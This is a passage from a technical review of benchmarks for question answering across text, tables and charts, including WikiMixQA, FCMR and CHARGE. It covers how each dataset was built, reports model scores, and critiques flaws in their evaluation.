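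HiTab contains links of this kind too, and its annotators recorded them as spreadsheet formulas. In one sentence, the share of doctoral students supported by research assistantships is 10 points higher than the share supported by teaching assistantships. The table gives 37.3% and 27.7%, so the exact difference is 9.6 points. The annotators linked "10 points" to a formula that subtracts one cell from the other. When two annotators worked on the same 50 tables, their quantity links had an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

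Haoyu Dong, who worked on HiTab, also led the work on TTC-QuAli, which extends the links to charts. *Transformers Utilization in Chart Understanding* describes its two kinds of link:

- Single alignment connects a quantity to one cell or one chart element. On the mining page, the sentence's 188.10 billion yuan would link to the cell that contains 1881.0.
- Composite alignment connects a quantity to several cells or chart elements, which the model may have to combine. The same 188.10 billion yuan could link to the profits of the seven mining branches, which add up to it.

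For the task, Dong and colleagues adapted two older models to process text, tables and charts in sequence, with special markers separating the three. They also trained versions of the models to represent linked quantities similarly and unlinked ones differently. A number in a sentence and the chart bar that shows it should then have similar internal representations.

More recent models can attempt this without special training. In *Connecting Text and Charts Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Chowdhury (2026) has a model convert a chart into a table and then match each sentence to the table's rows. The test set has 350 charts from the Pew Research Center and 541 links that people verified. A language model wrote the sentences from ChartQA's questions and answers, so they are probably simpler than those in Pew's own articles. Chowdhury also built a browser extension that highlights the relevant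 part of a chart when a reader selects a sentence.

Such links would fix one of CT2C-QA's main weaknesses. With a complete set of links for a page, a program could find every other place where an answer appears, so researchers would not have to rely on what a checker happened to notice. They could then count redundant questions accurately, or remove them.

A joint question needs different facts that depend on each other. Links alone wouldn't produce such questions, because they connect a sentence, a cell and a bar that give the same fact.

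## How are questions made that need a table and a chart together?

Foroutan and colleagues built WikiMixQA by searching Wikipedia articles for pairs of tables and charts that cover the same subject but contain different facts. Language models helped match the pairs and wrote the questions, and people decided which questions to keep.

About a quarter of the questions combine a table with a chart. The published percentages work out to 483 questions about two tables, 260 about a table and a chart, and 258 about two charts. These counts add up to 1,001, one more than the official total.

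### Finding the articles

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| English Wikipedia in March 2022 | 4,291,914 tables in 1,480,422 articles |
| At least three tables | 392,223 articles |
| At least one likely chart | 15,164 articles |
| In one of seven topics | 7,258 articles |
| Check of image filenames | 4,292 articles |
| Questions written by a model | 3,528 questions |
| Questions checked by people | 2,001 questions |
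| Final benchmark | 1,000 questions from 526 articles |

Finding the charts was the hardest part of the search. The researchers downloaded about a million images and sorted them with a general-purpose image classifier. The classifier had no category for charts, so they kept the images it labelled as websites (about 90% of those kept) or oscilloscopes (about 10%, mainly line charts).

This method let through many images that weren't charts. Each of the 7,258 articles should have had at least one chart, but the researchers report an average of 0.6 per article, so roughly 40% or more had none. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict from the filenames which images were charts and, in the five largest categories, removed articles without any. Later, they used GPT-4-turbo to make the final classification from the images themselves.

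At this stage, 2,420 articles were on politics and only 80 were on the economy. To balance the topics, the researchers tried to take the same number of pairs from each and limited how many came from any one article. The final benchmark has about 223 questions on politics and 103 on the economy.

### Choosing related pairs

Most Wikipedia tables have no caption, so a small language model, Llama-3-8B, wrote a description of each one. GPT-4-turbo summarised each chart in fewer than 200 words. Another model then scored how similar the two descriptions were in each possible pair from an article.

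For each kind of pair, the researchers averaged the scores across topics and kept pairs that scored between this average and 0.9. They also left out tables with fewer than 512 characters, which contain too little information for a good question.

For example, an article about a country's economy might include a chart of unemployment by year, with a peak in 2013, and a table of inflation for the same years. A reader needs both to answer "What was inflation in the year when unemployment peaked?", because the chart shows the year and the table lists the inflation rate.

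If the table listed the country's largest ports instead, it would share no year or other item with the chart, so a model could only produce two unrelated questions joined by "and". The lower limit is meant to remove pairs like this.

If the chart plotted the same inflation figures as the table, a reader could answer any question about those figures from either one alone. Foroutan and colleagues don't explain their upper limit of 0.9, but it is probably meant to remove such redundant pairs.

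A score between the limits doesn't guarantee a usable pair. An unemployment chart for 1980–2000 and an inflation table for 2010–2020 could have very similar descriptions but no year in common. The researchers found this fault in some of their generated questions, and they also found charts that covered unrelated regions.

*ChartWalker* (2026), a benchmark of questions that span several charts, criticises an earlier one, ChartMRAG, for a similar reason. ChartMRAG connects charts that are similar in meaning, which produces incoherent chains of reasoning. *ChartWalker* instead builds a network of the people, places and other things in the charts, then writes questions that follow its connections. For the economy article, such a network would link the chart to the table through the year 2013. The questions need a shared item that leads from one source to the other, and a network provides this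 more directly than a similarity score does.

### Writing and checking the questions

GPT-4-turbo received both items in a pair and wrote three multiple-choice questions, one about each item and one about both. The prompt required that the third question "can be answered ONLY by combining the information" from both items. Each question had four options and an explanation of the correct answer.

A second model, InternVL2-Llama3-76B, then checked the questions. It received both items and judged whether they contained enough information to answer each question. For questions that passed, it then judged whether GPT-4-turbo's answer was correct.

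This tests whether the two items are enough to answer the question, but not whether both are needed. A question that can be answered from the inflation table alone would pass, because the table is one of the items supplied.

The check was also poor at finding usable questions. The researchers originally planned to keep only the candidates that passed. Instead, they gave human annotators 938 that had passed and 1,063 chosen at random from the rest. About 515 of the final 1,000 questions had passed the check, so the yields were:

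- 515 of 938 candidates that passed, or 55%
- 485 of 1,063 candidates that failed, or 46%

If the 938 were all the candidates that passed, 2,590 had failed. At a yield of 46%, nearly 1,200 of those were usable, more than twice as many as the check would have kept.

Including questions that one model did not consider answerable also made the benchmark fairer. Without them, it would have favoured that model and others like it, and would probably have been too easy. Foroutan and colleagues cite greater diversity as the benefit.

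Three master's students in computer science annotated all 2,001 candidate questions. They first judged whether a question could be answered only by combining the two items. If so, they checked the answer and whether the wrong options were plausible. By majority vote, they judged 595 questions correct as written. Another 405 needed small edits, for example because they had more than one right answer or too much detail.

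This is much stronger evidence of joint questions than the labels in TAT-QA, many of which an audit found to be wrong. But the researchers don't report how often the three students agreed, and they didn't test models with one of the two items removed. That test could reveal shortcuts a person might miss, such as answer options that make one item unnecessary.

The students also seem to have compared only the table and the chart, without searching the rest of the article. As in OTT-QA, a question may therefore no longer need both when the model has more text. For example, a sentence elsewhere might give the inflation rate for the year when unemployment peaked.

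### Results in the three settings

Foroutan and colleagues supplied tables as HTML and charts as images in the oracle setting, and screenshots of the article in the whole-page setting. The table gives accuracy in percent for people, the four commercial models and three of the eight open (downloadable) models.

| Model | Blind | Oracle | Whole-page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
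| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3 | 70.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.7 | 69.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.3 | 67.5 | 24.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 3.3 | 27.7 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.4 | 23.2 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.7 | 14.1 | Not tested |
| People | Not tested | 87.5 | Not tested |
| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

When given the evidence, the top three commercial models score within two points of each other, which is too close to rank them on 1,000 questions. People scored 16 points higher than GPT-4o, although Foroutan and colleagues don't say how many questions people answered. Some of the 12.5% of questions that people got wrong may have faulty reference answers.

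These scores are history. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appear to be no published WikiMixQA results for newer ones.

### Why are some blind scores close to zero?

Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered four of 1,000 questions correctly (0.4%) in the blind test. Foroutan and colleagues consider the low blind scores unsurprising because the questions require context, but picking a letter at random for every question would usually score between 22% and 28%.

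Qwen probably hardly ever picked a letter. The blind prompt allows the reply "Unable to determine", which earns no credit. If a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions and guesses at random, its expected score is *a*/4. Claude's 11.3% would then mean it answered about 45% of the questions, and Qwen's 0.4% that it answered fewer than 2%. Replies that the scoring program couldn't read would also lower the score.

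A model may therefore get a low blind score only because it declined to answer some questions. GPT-4o's score of 33.5% is also hard to interpret, because if it declined any questions, its accuracy on the ones it tried was higher.

The oracle prompt calls for a letter and includes no option to decline. InternVL2.5-78B rose from 3.3% in the blind setting to 27.7% in the oracle setting, but random guessing would give about the same oracle score, so the model may have gained nothing from the tables and charts. A fairer blind test would require a letter for every question or report the number of refusals separately.

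### Can the open models' scores be right?

Seven of the eight open models scored between 22.9% and 27.9% in the oracle setting, about the same as guessing. Model size made little difference. InternVL2.5 scored 23.2% in its smallest version, which has about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and up to 27.7% in its largest, which has 78 billion.

Foroutan and colleagues conclude that open models have fundamental difficulties with this kind of reasoning, but that is hard to reconcile with other results. Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.5% on ChartQA, so it could read charts. Nearly half the WikiMixQA questions involve only tables, which the models received as text. In *Format Matters*, open models from the same families did better with tables in that form. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 24% on WikiMixQA's two-table questions.

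A technical fault seems more likely than such a complete inability to reason. Long HTML tables may have exceeded a limit on input length, or the program may have parsed the replies incorrectly. The published code has a separate script for the open models, so a single error there could have affected all of them.

Llama-3.2-11B's results are the best evidence of a fault. It scored 28% on questions about two charts but only 2% (11 of 483) on questions about two tables. Guessing at random would have got about 120 right. The prompt for two tables mistakenly refers to "the following chart and table", which may have led the model to reply that the chart was missing.

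The results tables also contain at least one copying error. In the breakdown by topic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the same seven scores as the smallest InternVL2.5 model. The two models' scores differ for each type of pair, so one set of topic scores probably replaced the other by mistake. The model versions are uncertain too, because the experiment description lists Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL, while the results are for Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5-VL. The text also swaps "open-source" and "closed-source" in several places.

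All this casts little doubt on the commercial models' oracle scores, which are far above chance and consistent with the breakdown by type of pair. The open models' scores are too doubtful to use until someone repeats the test.

### What the whole-page setting adds

GPT-4o lost 16 points when it was given the whole page, Claude lost 35, and the two Gemini models lost 43 and 46. Foroutan and colleagues attribute these losses to the difficulty of finding evidence in a long document, but the whole-page setting differs from the oracle setting in several other ways.

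The oracle setting supplies tables as text, whereas the whole-page setting shows them only as images. The researchers turned each article into one tall image and cut it into strips 768 pixels high, overlapping by 32 pixels. A tall table can span two or more strips, with its column headings only in the first. Wikipedia also displays most images as thumbnails, so the charts in the screenshots were probably smaller and harder to read than the original files used in the oracle setting.

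The screenshot software cut off the ends of very long articles, so questions about tables or charts there may have become unanswerable. The researchers don't say how many questions this affected.

The whole-page prompt also allows "Unable to determine" as an answer, which makes Gemini 2.0 Pro's published score of 23.5% hard to interpret. The model could have guessed every answer, which would mean that it couldn't use the screenshots at all. It could also have answered a third of the questions with the same 70% accuracy as in the oracle setting and declined the rest, which would mean that it read the screenshots well when it found the evidence, but often gave up.

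GPT-4o scored 55.2%, so it could often find and combine evidence from the screenshots. But its 16-point loss is a poor measure of how much searching lowers accuracy, because it includes the effects of blurred charts, split tables and missing content. Giving models the two relevant items as they appear in the screenshots would separate these effects from the effect of searching.

### Are mixed pairs harder?

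The commercial models' oracle scores don't show that questions about a table and a chart are harder than questions about two tables or two charts. They should be harder if combining different modalities were especially difficult.

| Model | Two tables | Table and chart | Two charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3 | 70.4 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
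| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.1 | 69.2 | 53.5 |

GPT-4o did equally well on questions about two tables, two charts, or one of each. The other models did best with two tables and worst with two charts, and the Gemini models scored more than 20 points higher on tables than on charts. Reading charts seems to have caused more trouble than moving between a table and a chart, although the three types contain different questions and may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

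*SynthDocBench* (2026) found the opposite in long documents, where cross-modal questions were the hardest for all six models tested. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because those questions combine charts with prose and also require the model to find the evidence.

All four commercial models did worst on questions about the economy, scoring 52% to 61%, compared with 65% to 77% on other topics. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that these questions often require comparing values in bar and line charts. This explanation fits the Gemini models' weakness with charts, but not GPT-4o's equal scores on charts and tables. Faulty questions would also lower every model's score, and the topic has only 103 questions.

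### What counts as a chart?

The benchmark takes its very broad definition of a chart from Wikipedia's article on charts. The definition includes data graphs, maps with added information, and specialised kinds such as chord charts for musicians and record charts, which rank popular music.

Election maps and record charts require different skills. To read an election map, a model may have to match a region's colour to a legend and know where the region is. A record chart is a ranked list, so reading it is much like reading a table.

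Foroutan and colleagues don't give separate scores for these types or say how many of each the benchmark contains, so a score on questions about two charts could reflect skill with maps as much as graphs. This makes it risky to compare WikiMixQA with ChartQA or CT2C-QA, where "chart" means a graph of data.

### The limits the researchers acknowledge

Foroutan and colleagues point out that their questions cover only seven topics and Wikipedia-style content, and that the benchmark doesn't yet support more complex chains of reasoning. Each question uses two items, so none requires a model to follow evidence through three or more. They published the questions, tables and images partly so that others could write harder questions.

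They also acknowledge that the whole-page test used screenshots without the article's text. Many models could accept both, and the text might have made the evidence easier to find. Because of memory limits, their code gives one small open model only the first 15 screenshots, while the average document has about 24 pages.

WikiMixQA's questions are not designed to need the article's prose. The annotators required only that the two tables or charts be necessary, and the oracle setting leaves the prose out. The survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless lists text as an input to WikiMixQA, along with images and charts.

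## How can a question be made to need text, a table and a chart at once?

WikiMixQA searched for tables and charts that happened to contain different facts, whereas FCMR creates the difference. Kim and colleagues start from a table of company finances, plot one column as a chart and delete that column from the table, so a model can find the plotted figures only in the chart.

### How the generator builds an item

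FCMR uses the annual reports, called 10-Ks, that companies listed in the US must file, and Compustat, a database that records company accounts in standard columns. Kim and colleagues kept the companies that had both for every year from 2019 to 2023, then took the 101 with the highest sales in 2023. Scripts and language models turn this material into test items:

1. A script picks three companies and seven financial columns at random. Each company has one row per year, which makes 15 rows.
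2. The script plots one column as a line, bar, scatter or pie chart. It deletes that column from the table and keeps the other six.
3. It adds a passage of three consecutive paragraphs from each company's annual report.
4. GPT-4o mini picks out facts from the passages, and templates produce statements about the table and the chart. Each statement takes one hop. Table statements compare a value with a threshold, or add or subtract two values. Chart statements describe a trend or a ranking.
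5. The generator joins statements that share a company, replacing the company's name in one with a description from another, much as Compose does in MultiModalQA. Two statements make a two-hop statement, and adding another makes a three-hop statement.
6. GPT-4o rewords the result, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejects versions whose meaning has changed.

To make a false statement, the generator swaps in a different company from the same item. Human reviewers checked 10% of the items at each difficulty level and decided that only the three-hop items needed a full review. They marked 22 of those 714 items (3%) for revision.

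### A three-hop statement, step by step

One statement describes a company without naming it. It says that this company expects about $169 million in sublease income over five years. It also says that the company had the lowest net change in other assets and liabilities in any year when Verizon's other assets, minus its net cash flow from investing, came to less than 25,063.5 (in millions of dollars). To check the statement, a model needs all three sources:

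1. The table has both Verizon figures. For 2019, the calculation is 3,875 − (−17,581) = 21,456, which is below the threshold. For 2023, it is 5,239 − (−23,432) = 28,671, which is too high. Only 2019 qualifies.
2. The chart shows the net change in other assets and liabilities, so the model must find the company with the lowest value in 2019.
3. The text shows that Salesforce is the company expecting the sublease income. The statement is true only if the chart also leads to Salesforce.

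The statement is false, so the chart must lead to another company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped the chart and called the statement true.

The original question is harder to follow than this paraphrase because it uses Compustat's column codes, which an analyst wouldn't do. The codes are "ao" for other assets, "ivncf" for net cash flow from investing and "aoloch" for the plotted quantity. The prompt doesn't explain them, but a model can match them to the table and chart headings without knowing what they mean, so the task tests little knowledge of accounting.

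### Three statements, marked all or nothing

Each FCMR item has three statements, of which any number from zero to three may be true. The model must list the true ones, and it gets credit only if the whole list is right.

| Level | Items | What each statement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 757 | One source |
| Medium | 728 | Two of the three sources |
| Hard | 714 | Text, table and chart |

An Easy item is therefore three single-source questions graded together. It requires all three modalities only because its statements come from different sources. In a Hard item, each statement requires combining information from more than one source.

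A model that guesses has a 50% chance of getting each statement right and a 12.5% (0.5³) chance of getting all three right. The eight possible answers are about equally common, so a model that always gives the same one also scores about 12.5%.

This rule makes a model look weaker than it is on individual statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 65.7% of the Hard statements correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all three statements right in 0.657³, or about 28%, of the items, close to its actual 30.4%. But 65.7% is still a weak result, since guessing gives 50%. A model could match it by reliably judging 31% of the statements correctly and guessing on the rest.

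Claude's scores on whole items fell from 75.4% on Easy to 50.8% on Medium and 30.4% on Hard. The cube roots of these scores suggest that its accuracy per statement fell much less steeply, from about 91% to 80% and 67%.

Generating each question cost $0.004, a twentieth of the cost for CT2C-QA. That comes to less than $9 for all 2,199 questions, so the figure can't include the reviewers' time. Kim and colleagues also used the generator to build a similar dataset about materials, with each material taking the place of a company.

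### Scores on FCMR

The table shows the percentage of items that models got fully right, first with the chart as an image and then with a table that *DePlot* extracted from it.

| Model and chart format | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, image | 75.4 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracted table | 66.8 | 46.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o, image | 64.2 | 43.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o, extracted table | 68.7 | 49.2 | 32.9 |
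| GPT-4o mini, image | 49.1 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, extracted table | 57.6 | 26.5 | 12.6 |
| Random choice | 12.2 | 12.9 | 12.3 |

Chart-to-table conversion raised GPT-4o's score at every difficulty level. It raised Claude's score only on Hard items and lowered it at the other two levels. Claude may have read simple charts better than *DePlot* did but handled long chains of reasoning better when all the evidence was text, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

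In FCMR, scores fall as the number of hops rises, but each additional hop also adds a modality, so the two effects can't be separated. More hops don't always make a question harder. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), models did worse on three-hop questions than on two-hop or four-hop ones, probably because questions about sets of images, the hardest type, take three hops.

Kim and colleagues tested some newer models on 100 randomly chosen Hard items. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 43%, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32%. With so few items, each score could be off by nearly ten points. Claude scored 46% on the same number of items when the researchers converted all the evidence to text, listed the reasoning stages in the prompt and had the model revise its answer. These changes raised the score by about as much as switching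 to o1.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no FCMR accuracy scores appear to have been published for today's leading models. In *CRIT*, Sung, Lyu and colleagues (2026) raised the FCMR F1 score of Idefics2, a small open model, from 40.5 to 50.5 by training it on other data, including their own cross-modal questions. F1 isn't comparable with all-or-nothing accuracy.

### Does every hop matter?

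When Kim and colleagues withheld the charts from FCMR's Hard items, GPT-4o's score fell from 24.4% to 14.7%, almost to chance. They take this as evidence that the benchmark is fairly free of contamination.

However, FCMR's standard prompt tells the model to mark a statement false if the information needed to judge it is missing. Without the chart, a model that follows this instruction will answer "None" to nearly every item, which is correct for about one in eight. If the researchers used that prompt in this test, GPT-4o would have scored close to chance even if it remembered the figures from training, which is possible because the companies' accounts are public.

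The test is better evidence that the items contain little redundant information. If the text or the table often contained the plotted figures, GPT-4o could have used them without breaking the rule. Some items still contain near-substitutes for those figures. In one, the chart shows operating income before depreciation and the table shows it after. Ranking companies by either figure will often give the same order, but substituting one for the other misled Claude in this item.

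Kim and colleagues report no similar test without the table, and some statements may not need it. In the Verizon statement, the table is used only to identify the year 2019. If the same company had the lowest value in the chart in all five years, a model could judge the statement from the chart and the text alone. This may happen often, because large companies differ greatly in size and their ranking may not change from year to year.

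Other statements describe a company that meets one condition in the table and another in the chart. With only three companies, one condition may be enough to identify the right company. A model can also reject a false statement as soon as the company named in the text fails either condition. Deleting the plotted column from the table keeps the same number from appearing in both the table and the chart, but it doesn't guarantee that the model needs every number.

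Kim, Bang and colleagues (2025), some of whom had helped build FCMR, report in *OMHBench* that every FCMR statement leads from the chart to the text. Scores fell when they rewrote half the statements to lead from the text to the chart, so a model's FCMR score depends partly on the direction of the chain.

OMHBench, their own benchmark, corrects several of these faults. It splits data about ten companies, countries, cities or foods into three tables, then presents one as text, one as a chart and one as speech. Each question comes in all six orders of the three modalities. Letters replace the names, so a model can't rely on what it remembers about a familiar company. The benchmark also leaves out figures that a model could calculate from others. When the researchers removed each modality in turn, almost no questions could still be answered.

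On the simpler half of OMHBench, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 78.3%, but its score ranged from 60.2% to 98.4% depending on the order of the modalities. It averaged 49.4% on the harder half, where the model must keep track of groups of companies or other items across steps and then do a calculation. Chains that ended in speech, which FCMR doesn't use, were the hardest, so these scores are only a rough guide to how a newer model would do on FCMR.

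### The price of drawing charts by script

FCMR covers real companies, but its charts are synthetic. A script generates them using seven colours and varies the plotting software, the chart type, the font (from a list of 16) and the thickness of lines and bars. A designer of a real report might also add notes, highlight one year or combine two kinds of chart. Kim and colleagues avoided charts whose values would be hard to tell apart by eye, so their charts may be easier to read than real ones.

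FCMR's mix of chart types also differs from that of real reports. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,906 charts and similar graphics from 10-Ks, of which 55.0% were bar charts, 30.6% pie charts and 12.7% line charts. Scatter plots therefore made up at most 1.7%, yet FCMR uses them at every difficulty level. It uses pie charts only in Easy items.

### Starting from real documents

*Benchmarking Multimodal RAG through a Chart-based Document Question-Answering Generation Framework* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHARGE, a method for building questions from documents that already contain text and charts. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for evidence before writing an answer. Because these documents were written for readers, their text and charts often repeat each other, and CHARGE has to find and avoid the repetition.

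GPT-4o first breaks the text into short facts, such as "33% of U.S. adults say they use TikTok". For charts, a separate program reads the values from the image, and GPT-4o turns them into similar facts.

CHARGE then checks whether each fact appears in only one modality. GPT-4o looks for each chart fact in both the chart and the accompanying text, and CHARGE keeps the fact only if GPT-4o finds it in the chart and not in the text. It applies the same test in reverse to facts from the text.

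Finally, GPT-4o combines two related facts into a question. In one example, a chart shows that 33% of US adults use TikTok, and according to the text of another document, 62% of those users go there for product reviews or recommendations. The question asks what share of all US adults use TikTok for that purpose. Calculating the answer, 0.33 × 0.62 or about 20%, requires both facts.

In the version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, *Benchmarking Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation on Chart-based Documents*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use stricter checks. They connect the facts from all the documents in a network and discard both facts in any pair with the same meaning. They test each finished question with a language model and keep it only if the model answers correctly when given both facts behind the question, but incorrectly when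 given either one alone or neither.

This directly tests whether a question needs both facts, which neither WikiMixQA's automatic check nor FCMR's generator does. But the model is given isolated facts instead of whole documents, so a question could pass even if a sentence that GPT-4o overlooked contains the complete answer.

A question can also pass without requiring the model to connect the facts. One question uses a chart about tipping and a passage about holidays, and its answer is that 2% of adults tip more than 20%, while 46% don't use all their time off. A model needs both sources only because the question asks for two separate things. In the TikTok question, the model must combine the two figures. Yang and colleagues don't say how many questions are of each kind.

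### What the CHARGE benchmark contains

Chart-MRAG Bench has 4,738 questions about 267 documents from the Pew Research Center's website. The documents appeared between September 2023 and September 2024 and contain 627 charts. Only 1,204 of the questions combine text with a chart, and none uses a table.

CHARGE produced 9,600 candidate questions. Manual review removed 2,631 for errors in values read from charts and another 1,103 for redundancy. Twelve annotators with master's degrees then helped choose the final set. Three of them reviewed each question, and at least two had to approve it.

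This took 34 working days, and the annotators were paid $28.50 an hour. If all twelve worked eight hours every day, their pay came to about $93,000, or nearly $20 per question in the benchmark. That is an upper estimate, but even a tenth of it would be hundreds of times FCMR's generation cost.

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy with a metric called Correctness, which gives a reply credit only if it contains every fact in the reference answer and no others. Four language models judge each reply, and their marks are averaged. One of the judges, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also had the highest score, so its lead over GPT-5 may partly come from rating its own replies too highly.

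Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 71.2% and GPT-5 scored 68.8% when given the correct evidence. The best model in the 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 58.2%. In the blind setting, without the evidence, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.2%, so models could rarely answer by guessing or from memorized data. When models had to work from search results, the best score was 32.7%.

The table breaks down the scores with the correct evidence.

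| Facts needed | Questions | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from text | 499 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| One from a chart | 763 | 72.8 | 69.6 |
| Two from text, same document | 666 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Two from charts, same document | 587 | 42.8 | 38.8 |
| One from each, same document | 746 | 48.3 | 42.3 |
| Two from text, different documents | 547 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| Two from charts, different documents | 472 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
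| One from each, different documents | 458 | 58.2 | 56.3 |

Both models answered nearly all the text questions correctly, even when they had to use two documents. Most of their errors involved charts, but chart reading alone doesn't explain the low scores on mixed questions. If Claude were as accurate on each fact in a mixed question as it was on single-fact questions, it would get about 71% of the mixed questions right (0.980 × 0.728). It scored 48% and 58%.

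Combining text with charts may be difficult in itself, or the chart facts in CHARGE's mixed questions may be harder to read than those in its single-fact questions. Testing the same facts separately and together would distinguish between these explanations.

To test redundant evidence, Yang and colleagues also wrote 100 questions that both the text and a chart could answer, but with different precision. For example, the text might say "one third" where the chart showed 35.2%. Models tended to use the text even when the chart was more precise.

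### Removing the overlap from real documents

Sung and colleagues combine the two approaches by editing real scientific papers. A language model finds sentences that repeat what a figure or table shows, such as specific numbers and comparisons, and the researchers delete those sentences but leave the charts and tables unchanged. FCMR similarly removes repeated values from the table.

One paper generates questions that link text to a figure or table, then filters them with three language models. It discards a question only if all three models can answer it from one modality, so a question survives even if two of them can. This makes the filter weaker than CHARGE's. Annotators also checked the test questions by hand, leaving 383 about scientific papers.

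GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, got only 8.4% and 11.5% of these questions exactly right. Their F1 scores, which give credit for partly matching answers, were about 14%, so differences in wording explain only part of the low accuracy.

Designers can sometimes use the overlap between text and chart instead of removing it. *SynthDocBench* includes some questions that ask a model to check a claim in the text against a chart, or to find where the two disagree. The model needs both sources because it has to compare how they report the same fact. The text and chart must disagree in some cases, or a model could answer correctly by always saying that they match.

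### Control or realism?

FCMR gives researchers the most control. They can choose which figures appear in each modality, how many hops a statement takes and how often each answer is correct. They can also easily replace the test if its questions leak into training data. This makes FCMR useful for finding where a chain of reasoning fails, but its coded wording and scripted charts make it a poor guide to how well a model would help someone read an actual annual report.

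CHARGE is a better test of reading real documents because its charts and passages come from published research. Its questions are still artificial, since a program chooses which facts to combine, and few readers would ask about tipping and holidays together. CHARGE also allows less control over difficulty and requires paid checkers to catch errors in the values read from charts.

| | FCMR | CHARGE |
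|---|---|---|
| Source | Company accounts and annual reports | Pew Research Center documents |
| Charts | Drawn by a script | Published charts |
| Most modalities in one question | Three | Two |
| How it prevents redundancy | Deletes the plotted column | Discards repeated facts |
| Test that each fact is needed | None | Yes, with a language model |
| Main cost | $0.004 per question for generation | Expert review |

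CHARGE's test of whether each fact is needed would be easy to add to FCMR. The generator already has every value in its database, so a script could remove the table, chart and text conditions from each statement in turn and check whether the answer stayed the same. It could then discard any statement that didn't need all three.

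## Which reasoning skills do the questions test, and where do models fail?

Two questions can use the same sources but require very different reasoning, such as reading one table cell or summing ten rows. A model's overall score doesn't show which kinds of question it got wrong, so some researchers trace errors to particular skills. The examples below use the invented library page, which has text about visits and opening hours, a table of visits and staff, and a line chart of monthly loans.

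| Skill | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the modality | "How many staff work at the Harbour branch?", where nothing in the wording points to the table |
| Looking up a value | Finding the cell where the Harbour row meets the staff column |
| Estimating an unlabelled value | "How many books did Harbour lend in June?", if the chart prints no numbers |
| Matching across sources | Recognising that "Mill Rd" in the chart is "Mill Road" in the table |
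| Arithmetic | "How many visits did Harbour receive per member of staff?" |
| Comparison and ranking | "Which branch received the most visits?" |
| Reading a trend | "Did Mill Road's loans rise every month from September to December?" |
| Filtering by a condition | "How many visits went to branches with at least five staff?" |
| Chaining steps | "Does the branch that lent the most books in December open on Sundays?" |
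| Recognising that no answer exists | "How many staff worked at Harbour ten years ago?" |

### Which datasets test which skills?

| Skill | CT2C-QA | WikiMixQA | FCMR | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the modality | Most questions | Whole-page setting only | Yes, but easy | ManyModalQA |
| Looking up a value | Most questions | Yes | Text and table | HybridQA |
| Estimating an unlabelled value | Probably rare | Share unknown | No | PlotQA |
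| Matching across sources | Claimed, barely present | Most questions | Medium and Hard | MultiModalQA |
| Arithmetic | Some | Share unknown | Table only | FinQA, TAT-QA |
| Comparison and ranking | Some | Share unknown | Rankings from charts only | MultiModalQA |
| Reading a trend | A few | Share unknown | Chart only | None |
| Filtering by a condition | Share unknown | Share unknown | Table only | SPARTA |
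| Chaining steps | Claimed, barely present | Two sources | Two or three hops | HybridQA, SPARTA |
| Recognising that no answer exists | Claimed, barely present | No | No | None |

The evidence for the CT2C-QA entries is limited. Zhao and colleagues sorted 100 questions per modality by hand and reported shares of 24% for comparisons and 17% for categories. A question could count in both groups, so at least 59% belonged to neither, and most of those are probably look-ups. If the sample was 300 questions in all, the 24% could be off by about five points either way. That figure also combines arithmetic with comparison, so the share of each is unknown.

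CT2C-QA probably requires little estimation either. Its chart answers include values such as 0.1% and −4.7, and Keyword Match allows no margin of error, so a reader who estimated these values from an axis would usually be marked wrong. The researchers' own system also starts by extracting printed text and numbers from each chart.

FCMR does not test estimation, because its chart statements concern only trends and rankings, which a model can judge without knowing any value on the chart. None of the three datasets properly tests whether a model recognises that an answer is missing. Under FCMR's prompt, a statement with missing evidence counts as false, and WikiMixQA gives no credit for "Unable to determine".

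### Where models failed on FCMR

Kim and colleagues divide the work on FCMR into four stages:

1. **Planning:** working out which values the statement requires.
2. **Modality identification:** recognising which source contains each value.
3. **Information retrieval:** extracting the value from that source.
4. **Information reasoning:** applying the statement's conditions to the values.

A Hard item has three statements, each with three sources, so a model that checks everything goes through 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 stages. Even if a model got each stage right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 36 right in only about a third of the items.

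The researchers followed the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro through 40 Hard items. In most items, the models went wrong before finishing the first statement. They usually handled the first source well but often failed to retrieve a value from the second or reason about it. GPT-4o did better than Claude on the first source and worse from the second onwards.

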